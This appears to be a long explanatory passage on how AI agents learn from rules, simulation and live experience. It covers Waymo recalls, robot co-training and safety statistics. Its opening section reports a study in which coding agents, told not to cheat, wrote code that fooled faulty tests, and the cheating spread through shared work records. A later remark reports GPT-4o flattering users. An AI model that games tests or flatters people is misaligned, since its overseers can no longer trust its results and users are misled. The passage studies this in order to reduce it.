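When agents share a record of their work, one agent's mistake becomes part of what the others learn from. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. All the models had fixed weights, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read.

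Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Honest agents could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Cheating agents wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file that listed what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents also cheated when the file was empty. If the instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 did so, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

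Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats still cheated. The rejected code, unlike the honest code, contained a method that passed the test. Vaid therefore suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better than labelling them.

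Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

The effect could continue into a new task. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. Vaid also gave the second problem to new agents that could read the earlier agent's notes but not its conversation. These agents cheated 39% of the time when the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% when its first record had been empty, so the notes in this experiment passed on little of the tendency to cheat. Notes aren't necessarily safe in general, because an agent's memory may store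 the cheating code itself. When Vaid showed agents a cheat and presented it as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 copied it.

In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled work, and the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so cheating did not always carry over.

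Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models Vaid tested were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, though the effect was sometimes weaker. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Some models are therefore more susceptible than others, perhaps because of how their developers trained them. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread without a planted example.

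### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", believe that experience will become the main source of agents' knowledge. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data are running out as a source of improvement, and that an agent that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their own actions.

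AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a computer checking each step. This is good evidence that an agent can go far beyond its recorded data when it has a reliable way to check its work. It is weaker evidence about customer service or companionship, because no program can check whether the agent has really helped.

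Silver and Sutton consider the choice of reward crucial, and recommend signals that measure an action's consequences rather than a person's advance judgement of it. An expert who approves a cake recipe is judging it in advance, while someone who has eaten the cake can report a consequence. On this view, GPT-4o's problem was partly that users rated its advice before trying it. Cursor's signals are closer to measuring consequences, because programmers see whether the code works.

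But a measured consequence can also be the wrong target, so Silver and Sutton propose a two-level reward. If a user asks to get fitter, a network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The system would adjust that network over time according to the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that this would let people fix a badly chosen reward step by step, before it did serious harm.

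Cursor's experience supports the first half of this argument, because the company found and repaired two faults in its reward while the system was in use. However, engineers made the repairs after noticing something odd, and user satisfaction did not correct the reward automatically. GPT-4o is a direct problem for the second half, because users' approval helped cause the fault. A person who enjoys flattery will not report it as a mistake. Silver and Sutton accept that their method does not guarantee that an agent will do what people want, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

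They also expect the need for real-world experience to limit how fast AI can improve, since drug trials and materials experiments take time. The same limit applies to robots, as the hours of espresso-making show, but hardly to software agents, which can get reactions from many users at once. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, but a hidden flaw in an edit may take months to be discovered.

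## How does a driverless taxi service combine the three routes?

A taxi company can't let its cars experiment as freely as Cursor lets its coding agent, because a driving mistake can kill someone. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It combines written limits and maps with simulated driving and experience from real roads. When Waymo recalls its software over a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describing how the mistake arose and what Waymo did about it. These reports don't identify which parts of the software people wrote and which parts a network learned, so they aren't evidence for or against learning in general.

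### Limits, maps and miles

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a standard scale of driving automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving, with nobody ready to take over, but only in certain areas or conditions, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). These limits on where and when the car drives are hand-written knowledge. In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's formula, a limit lowers P(w), the probability of meeting a world w, for worlds that the policy π handles badly, without changing π.

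The taxis also drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes. A detailed map gives a car a belief about a junction before any sensor reading. Suppose the map makes a car 99% sure that there is a stop sign ahead, and its cameras miss one sign in five but never report a sign that isn't there. If the cameras report nothing, the probability of a sign is

0.99 × 0.2 / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01) = 0.198 / 0.208, or about 95%.

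A car without the map might start out 30% sure that there is a stop sign, because 30% of such junctions have one. After the same report, it would be only about 8% sure. The map helps a great deal if a branch hides the sign. But if workers removed the sign yesterday, the car with the map would still be 95% sure that it was there.

Most of the driving happens in simulation. In February 2026, Waymo reported that its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, at least ten times its nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. A simulation can start from a real drive. In one published example, the Waymo World Model, the company's learned simulator, begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then generates the rest of the scene as the taxi evades it.

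Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles on real roads by the end of June 2026. That included 92 million miles in Phoenix but fewer than 9 million in Atlanta, so the cars had more chance to encounter unusual local conditions in Phoenix than in Atlanta.

### From an incident to a new release

In the recall reports, Waymo releases every software change to the cars. None of the reports describes a car that changed its own software after a bad experience. Staff monitor the fleet for problems, and engineers look for the causes and develop fixes. A Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or approve an early release. Waymo then validates the new software and can install it in stages, so that a new mistake does not reach every car at once. A separate Safety Board decides whether to declare a recall.

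Because Waymo owns all its cars, a recall can be mostly paperwork. In the school-bus case, it had updated every car more than three weeks before it filed the report.

This process is live learning in the sense used so far, because experience on the road changes how the cars behave, but people decide what the fleet should learn from an incident. Every car can benefit from one car's mistake. The drawback is that a car can repeat the same mistake at the same junction until the new release arrives. Cursor can release a new model every five hours, while Waymo took eight weeks to repair its fleet after the first known school-bus event.

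### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which gives these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
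|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of a software release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
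| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report |

Two parts of the software together caused the mistake. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature existed before August without causing the problem. With the new prediction method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes formed the belief that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path, although the bus was still signalling it to stay.

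For example, suppose the feature makes a car move whenever its belief that it is blocking a bus exceeds 80%. With the old prediction method, that belief is usually about 20% beside a stopped school bus, so the feature has no effect. The new method raises it to 85% in a few encounters, and the car moves. The new method could still be more accurate across all traffic, in which case a test of its average accuracy would count it as an improvement. The fault would appear only in a test that ran the feature and the new method together beside a stopped school bus. When an agent is built from modules, as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez recommend for other reasons, a change that improves one module can make another act wrongly.

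Waymo's fix made staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out a higher priority than getting out of the way. Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses without describing them, so it may have changed the predictions too. Even without better predictions, the new order keeps a car stopped when it misjudges whether it is blocking the bus, but only if the car recognises that the bus is signalling.

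The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week that October, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Citations undercount the events, since the first known one did not lead to a citation, but the rate suggests why a small trial on real roads could easily have missed the fault. A simulator can produce as many school buses as engineers ask for, but they would still have had to think of testing whether a waiting car might infer that it was in the way.

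### Violations after the update

NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

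The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the new software handled these situations better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district said five of the incidents had happened in November, after Waymo announced the update. Waymo was still installing it until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

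That can't explain an incident on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB describes in its preliminary report. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

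Here the false information came from a person. The car had been right to stop, and the answer overrode its caution. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus's signals are on, and remote assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are on after a "No" is still

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8%.

A one-in-twelve chance of being wrong could be enough reason for the car to wait or ask again when children are nearby. If the car treats the assistant's answer as final, it loses the information from its own sensors.

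In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents that the regulator knows of happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is serious, but the number of violations could have risen even if the update lowered their rate. The fault was on the road for about two months before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Waymo's weekly mileage also roughly doubled, to more than four million miles. The later incidents may also have other causes, as the one in January did, and the inquiry is meant to find them. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

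### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), the flood swept it away.

The car had detected the danger but responded to it wrongly. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads its cars tended to slow but not stop for water that might be impassable.

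A car that is unsure how deep the water is has to weigh two mistakes against each other. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, D the harm of driving into deep water and S the harm of stopping for no reason. Stopping is better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × S, which means when

p > S / (S + D).

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p is above 1%. On a fast road, a needless stop is worse because a driver behind may not expect it. If that makes it 11 times as bad as before, the threshold rises to 10%. A car could estimate the depth well and still drive in because a person or a training process had weighted the two errors badly. It could also weight them correctly but underestimate the depth. It is unclear from Waymo's report which of these happened.

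That same day, before it had an answer, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, the Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The driving restriction was the quickest of Waymo's repairs because the company only had to identify the dangerous situations and keep the cars out of them. It did not have to understand the fault completely, retrain anything or predict how a new release would behave in water.

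Waymo could already simulate floods before the accident, having published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier. But that scene showed standing water on a quiet street, and the defect concerned faster roads. It isn't known whether Waymo had tested its software in a simulated flood like the one in San Antonio.

A limit of this kind depends on an accurate forecast and map. In May, heavy rain stranded another car in Atlanta even though the restrictions were in place. Limits also reduce the company's business and leave passengers without a ride. Waymo did not carry passengers in San Antonio again until September.

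On 11 May, the regulator noted in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and required an amended report describing it. By September, Waymo had improved its cars' ability to detect floodwater and change course, and had adjusted its weather alerts, according to CultureMap San Antonio. It is unclear whether those changes are the final remedy. On 18 November, several taxis still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo suspended its service in the city. The next week it suspended service there in advance because of expected rain and unusually high tides, according to KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026), so seven months after the accident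 it was still relying on limits when it expected floods.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

A third recall involved a problem that recurred after Waymo updated its software and lifted a limit on where its cars could drive. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

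NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may have occurred together. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, which is a false belief, or it might prioritise avoiding another hazard on the freeway too highly.

Waymo's remedy included new software that recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also got better at identifying planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

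The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's taxis were involved in eight incidents with closed lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another Waymo taxi drove briefly onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide. A new recall, reported on 30 November, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has no final remedy yet, so its taxis are staying off freeways.

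Construction zones are hard for a car that relies on a map, because the map shows a lane as open after workers have closed it. Waymo can add closures to the map if it learns about them beforehand. For the rest, the car has to follow the cones its sensors detect, even where they contradict the map.

Waymo announced another recall the same day because its cars did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to. It had already fixed that fault with new software. As with the school-bus fault, the cars moved off too early, but the two faults may have unrelated causes.

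### The crash record, and driving with less of a map

Despite these faults, Waymo has a good crash record. The company reports that through June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference using a broader measure of crashes: 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

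The institute examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 in four cities. In one of them, Austin, Waymo crashed more often than people did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study's data end before the software release that caused the school-bus fault. Later crash data might not reveal that fault either, because passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

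Tesla has long relied less on detailed maps, building its driving software mainly around cameras and networks trained on recordings from its customers' cars. Such a system can be easier to take to a new city and has fewer stored details that can go out of date, but it also has less stored information to use when a branch hides a stop sign. The institute's figures cover only Waymo, so they can't show which approach is safer. Even a comparison of the two companies' crash rates would not isolate the effect of the maps, because the companies also use different sensors and drive under different conditions.

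The flood also shows that a detailed map is useful because engineers can edit it. Waymo closed risky roads to its whole fleet within a day. A developer with simpler maps could also block a road or suspend service in bad weather. But if its software had no place to store a correction to a single lane or sign, that correction would be harder to make and might require retraining the network.

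## How do the routes compare in cost and in what can be checked?

Waymo can close a flooded road to its whole fleet within a day, but it takes far longer to show that new driving software is safe in floods. A comparison of the three routes should therefore include the time and money needed to check whether knowledge is right, as well as to gain it.

### The price of one number

The delivery robot needs to know how often its sensor reports "open" when a door is open. Suppose the true rate is near 80%, and the owner wants an estimate that is within 5 percentage points of it with 95% confidence. If the readings are independent, the number of open doors the robot has to test is

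n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that covers 95% of a bell curve, and 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of a single yes-or-no reading. Estimating the rate for closed doors, which is near 30%, takes another 323 trials, because readings vary more when the rate is closer to one half.

A robot that passes 25 open doors a day would collect its 246 readings in ten days. But 246 readings of the same door in the same light would reveal little about the rest of the building. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale, with robot recordings so similar that much of a dataset is effectively repeated.

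Running a simulator on 10,000 virtual doors can reduce the margin of sampling error to about 0.8 percentage points at almost no cost, but more runs can't remove the simulator's own bias. An engineer's guess needs no trials, but its error is unknown.

It is possible to express a simulator's bias as a number of real trials. The average of n real readings has a mean squared error of 0.16/n. A simulator that is typically wrong by b has a mean squared error of about b², however often it runs. The two are equally accurate when

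n = 0.16 / b².

A simulator that is typically 5 points off is therefore as informative as 64 real trials. One typically 10 points off is as informative as 16 trials, and one typically 20 points off is as informative as 4. The same formula applies to an engineer's guess, if someone has checked enough of that engineer's earlier guesses to know how far off they usually are.

If the owner weights the sources correctly, the 5-point simulator and 182 real trials together are as good as 246 real trials. The simulator adds as much information as 64 real trials, however many the robot has run, so it helps a lot after ten trials and hardly at all after a thousand.

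### What each route costs

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's design criteria include engineering work and computation, but a robot that learns from real tasks also takes a lot of human time. In *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded this time for five household tasks, such as throwing away rubbish and putting a pen in its place. Collecting 300 human demonstrations took 32 hours of work, or 6.4 minutes each, although the average demonstration lasted 2.4 minutes.

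The researchers then collected another 1,200 runs, half in simulation and half on the real robot, with a supervising program that took over when the policy got into trouble. These runs required about six more hours of human work, or 18 seconds each. After training on all 1,500 runs, the robot succeeded in 82.8% of attempts, compared with 68.4% after training on 600 human demonstrations that took 64 hours to collect. However, the higher figure includes attempts in which the supervising program helped, and that program still took over in about a third of attempts after the last round of training. The six hours also exclude the robot's time. *Physical AI* similarly criticizes the usual formulas for the cost of training, which count computation but omit robot time, operators and resets.

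The cost of starting to learn on real equipment varies widely. Zhou and colleagues built an agent that played Atari games through a camera, using less than $400 in parts, plus two computers. They contrast this with OpenAI's robot hand, which had 16 tracking cameras and a team of 16 people.

Policies trained on real data also work better where the data were collected than elsewhere. In *SimVLA* (2026), a policy trained on 200 real demonstrations per task in a mock kitchen scored 67.8% for task progress there, but 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. A policy trained entirely in simulation performed about equally well in all three places.

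The table compares the routes, mostly with examples from earlier sections. These come from very different systems, so they show the kind of cost involved but can't be used to calculate ratios between the columns.

| | Hand-written knowledge | Simulation | Live learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to start | Low for a narrow task: XCON's first 250 rules took three person-months | Often high: OpenAI's hand trained for months on 64 graphics processors and 920 computers | From $400 in parts for an Atari player to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for RECAP's robots |
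| Cost per further unit of experience | About $7 for each of Cyc's assertions | Computing time: the racing drone first trained for 50 minutes on one workstation | From 18 seconds of human work per run, with simulation's help, to 6.4 minutes per demonstration |
| Upkeep | About half of XCON's rules changed each year | New measurements: after an update to OpenAI's hand, an old policy's score fell from 18.8 to 4.0 | Old data: without replay, a robot's average over five tasks was 31 out of 100, against 97 with it |
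| Coverage of rare events | Only what someone foresees: special situations took twice as much of XCON's knowledge as the basic task | As many as engineers can generate, such as Waymo's elephant, but with uncertain realism | Poor: about one school-bus citation per 1.2 million Waymo miles |
| Fit to the local setting | Good while current: a map is wrong once workers close a lane | Varies: a humanoid succeeded in 84% of simulated trials and 33% of real ones | Good where the data come from: 67.8% in one kitchen, 21.3% in a pantry |
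| Harm while learning | None during writing, but a wrong rule can do harm in use | None until release | Real: Tay posted racist messages within a day |
| Ease of inspection | High: people can read and edit a rule | Mixed: people can read the equations but not the trained policy | Low for a network's weights, higher for written notes |

Live learning does worst on harm and rare events, and the two are connected because an agent can learn about a rare danger from its own work only by encountering it, perhaps several times.

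### How much real data can simulation replace?

In joint training, which robotics researchers call co-training, a policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations together. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, have it minimise

L = α × L(simulated) + (1 − α) × L(real).

Each L measures how poorly the policy predicts the movements in one set of demonstrations, and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. The researchers had 20 or 50 real demonstrations for each of six tasks. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the average success rate from 45.3% to 83.2%. Success at one task, closing a cabinet door, rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rose from 52.4% to 79.8%.

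A robot's success rate can depend on the share of training examples drawn from simulation. In one case, a humanoid learned to move a cup using 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. It succeeded 95% of the time when 99% of the training examples were drawn from simulation, but raising that share towards 99.9% cut the success rate to as low as 60%. A tiny amount of real data was apparently both necessary and sufficient to keep the policy suited to the real robot.

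Three other studies help show how many real demonstrations the simulated ones replaced. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), a cheap arm moved a chess king between two named squares after training first on 10,000 simulated demonstrations and then on real ones. In *FurnitureVLA* (2026), a two-armed robot assembled furniture after training on real demonstrations, with or without 50 simulated ones.

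| Task | Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with simulated data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Push a block | 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Push a block | 150 | 20 of 20 | Slightly fewer |
| Move a chess king | 32 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Move a chess king | 128 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Move a chess king | 256 | 5 to 10 of 25 | 14 to 17 of 25 |
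| Assemble furniture | 25 | Not reported | 12 of 15 |
| Assemble furniture | 50 | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

For pushing, 50 real demonstrations with simulation did almost as well as 150 without it. For chess, 32 real demonstrations with simulation did about as well as 256 without it, so simulation replaced roughly seven-eighths of the real data, though the success rate was only about 30%. The furniture result is much weaker evidence, because half the real data plus simulation beat all the real data alone by only one success in 15 attempts, which could easily be chance.

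The amount of real data at which simulation stops helping depends on the task. For pushing, simulation no longer helped once there were 150 real demonstrations, because real data alone already gave a perfect score. Maddukuri and colleagues found that it still helped with 400 real demonstrations on a harder task with several kinds of container. *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) fixed the simulated data at 10,000 runs and varied the real data. Success stopped rising after 200 real demonstrations, at 93.3%, compared with at most 73.3% for real data alone.

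Adding ever more simulated data also stops helping. Wei and colleagues studied this with a second simulator as a stand-in for the real world, so that they could test each policy 200 times. The average error in the policy's movements roughly followed

error ∝ S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587),

where S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and R the number from the stand-in. Doubling R cuts the error by 33%, while doubling S cuts it by 18%. By this formula, it takes about four times as much simulated data to match one doubling of the "real" data. But the success rate levelled off as S grew, and only more "real" data raised the ceiling.

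Simulation seems to help by filling gaps in the real data. Wei and colleagues traced one policy's movements on the real robot and found that most resembled the real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. It relied on the simulated ones in situations that the real ones did not cover. Once the gaps are filled, further simulation adds little. In *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026), adding about 1,500 simulated runs to 100 real demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from 52% to 86%, and the largest gains again came in conditions missing from the real data.

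If simulation works by filling gaps, it should matter which situations people simulate. *Active Generative Simulation* (2026) supports this. Across four real tasks, a policy trained only on real data succeeded in 19 of 80 attempts. Adding simulated scenes drawn uniformly raised the number of successes to 30, and adding scenes that a program had learned to choose raised it to 52.

More realistic simulated images do not always help. Wei and colleagues found that when the simulated physics did not match the target, policies did slightly worse if the images matched perfectly. The simulation and the target called for different movements, and the policy could no longer tell which one it was in. When the physics matched too, perfect images helped. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a policy has to represent the two settings similarly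 enough to share skills between them but differently enough to tell them apart.

People can also film themselves doing the task. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting simulated runs and human recordings about five times as fast as real-robot demonstrations. Adding both to 80 real demonstrations per task raised success in unfamiliar scenes from 8.8% to 62.5%. Part of that gain came from the human recordings rather than the simulation.

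### Many simulated trials or a few real ones

Policies are also easier to test in simulation. Kripner and Straka could run each simulated policy 1,000 times, enough to estimate its success rate to within about 3 percentage points. On the real arm, they ran each policy 25 times, and a person had to reset the king after every attempt. A result of 18 successes in 25 attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 52% to 86%.

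In the simulated tests, measuring how well a policy predicted held-out demonstrations was a poor substitute for such trials. With 100 demonstrations, the prediction error was lowest early in training, when the policy never succeeded, so choosing a policy by that error would have picked one that could not do the task. The error had more than doubled by the end of training, when the policy succeeded 10% of the time.

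Simulated trials are better than that, but they share the door simulator's weakness. *F4R* (2026) tested 24 policies on eight tasks, usually with 100 simulated and 20 real trials each. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.76, but the best policy for hanging up a cup succeeded in 80% of real trials and 20% of simulated ones.

The simulator ranked the three cup-hanging policies correctly, but its scores would have misled anyone comparing policies across tasks. In simulation, the weakest fruit-picking policy scored 25%, higher than the best cup-hanging policy, but it scored only 20% on the real robot.

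### What a clean record proves

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, separate three kinds of evidence that a robot is safe. A formal guarantee is a proof that the robot is safe if certain assumptions are true. Statistical evidence gives an upper bound on how often something goes wrong. Empirical evidence shows only that a method did well in particular tests. Kim, Park and colleagues warn against treating a high success rate as proof of safety, since a robot can do something dangerous while completing a task.

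Real use can provide statistical evidence, but for rare harms it takes a very large amount of use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much driving it would take to compare driverless cars with American drivers, who were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no worse.

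Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. If p is constant and the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. The cars pass the test once this chance is down to 5% for a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, because a worse fleet would be even less likely to have a clean record. So

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / p.

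With p = 1.09 / 100,000,000, n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even driverless cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. They would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, with a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

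More common events need fewer miles. By the same formula, about 3.9 million miles without an event would be enough for reported injuries, which occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes, which occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles. But a low rate of minor crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths, because the two can have different causes.

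The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same. Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles by June 2026, but they used many software releases over that distance. Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles without a death. On those miles alone, the 95% limit is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The earlier miles are evidence about the new release only to the extent that it behaves like the previous ones.

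Engineers can try to keep earlier evidence valid by showing that a change affects only certain situations. If a release changes only how the cars respond to floodwater, the evidence from dry roads still holds. The school-bus recall shows how this argument can fail, since a new way of predicting other road users made an older feature malfunction. The problem is worst for an agent that learns continuously, because the faster it changes, the less useful its past record is for predicting its present behaviour, even if most of the changes are improvements.

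### Testing a policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for testing whether a new policy is safe without letting it act. A policy that is already safe keeps working in the real setting while a candidate to replace it trains in a simulator. Dejavu then tests the candidate using only records of what the current policy did.

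This works because the two policies often take the same actions, only at different rates. Suppose the delivery robot now pushes doors gently 80% of the time and hard 20% of the time, and the candidate would do so 60% and 40% of the time. Each recorded hard push then counts 0.4/0.2 = 2 times, and each gentle one 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. If hard pushes damage a door 5% of the time and gentle ones 1%, the weighted records give

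0.8 × 0.75 × 1% + 0.2 × 2 × 5% = 2.6%,

which is exactly the damage rate the candidate would have. If the robot has never kicked a door, though, its records can't show what would happen if the candidate did.

The weights multiply over a sequence of actions. If each hard push has a weight of 2, a record of ten in a row would count 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, and a few unusual records could dominate the estimate. So Dejavu caps the combined weight, at about 2.7 in the experiments, and trains candidates to stay close to the current policy.

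To decide whether to accept a candidate, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, record by record, that the candidate's average harm is below the limit. If the harm is actually above the limit, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/a is at most a. The company can therefore check after every batch of records and stop as soon as the money reaches 1/a, while keeping the chance of a false pass at or below a.

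A company that tests candidates for years would eventually accept an unsafe one if each had the same chance of a false pass. Tangri and Calliess therefore set a limit for the system's whole lifetime. They allow a 10% chance that any policy ever in use is unsafe. Of this, 2.5 points cover the first policy, and 7.5 points are for all later ones. Dejavu releases the 7.5 points in shrinking shares:

1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 + … = 1.

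Half of the first share goes to the first candidate, and the rest is reserved for any others tested on the same records. The first candidate therefore has an allowance of about 1.9%, so its bets must turn one unit into about 53.

A poor simulator does not weaken the guarantee. It produces candidates that fail, or that need more real records to pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu 20 times on each of three tasks: running under a speed limit, reaching a goal past hazards and crossing a frozen lake. The "real" settings were also simulations, but they differed from the training simulations in motor strength, for example. In these settings, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million of the 10 million steps allowed for running, 8.65 million of the 10 million allowed for reaching the goal and 0.80 million of the 1 million allowed for crossing the lake.

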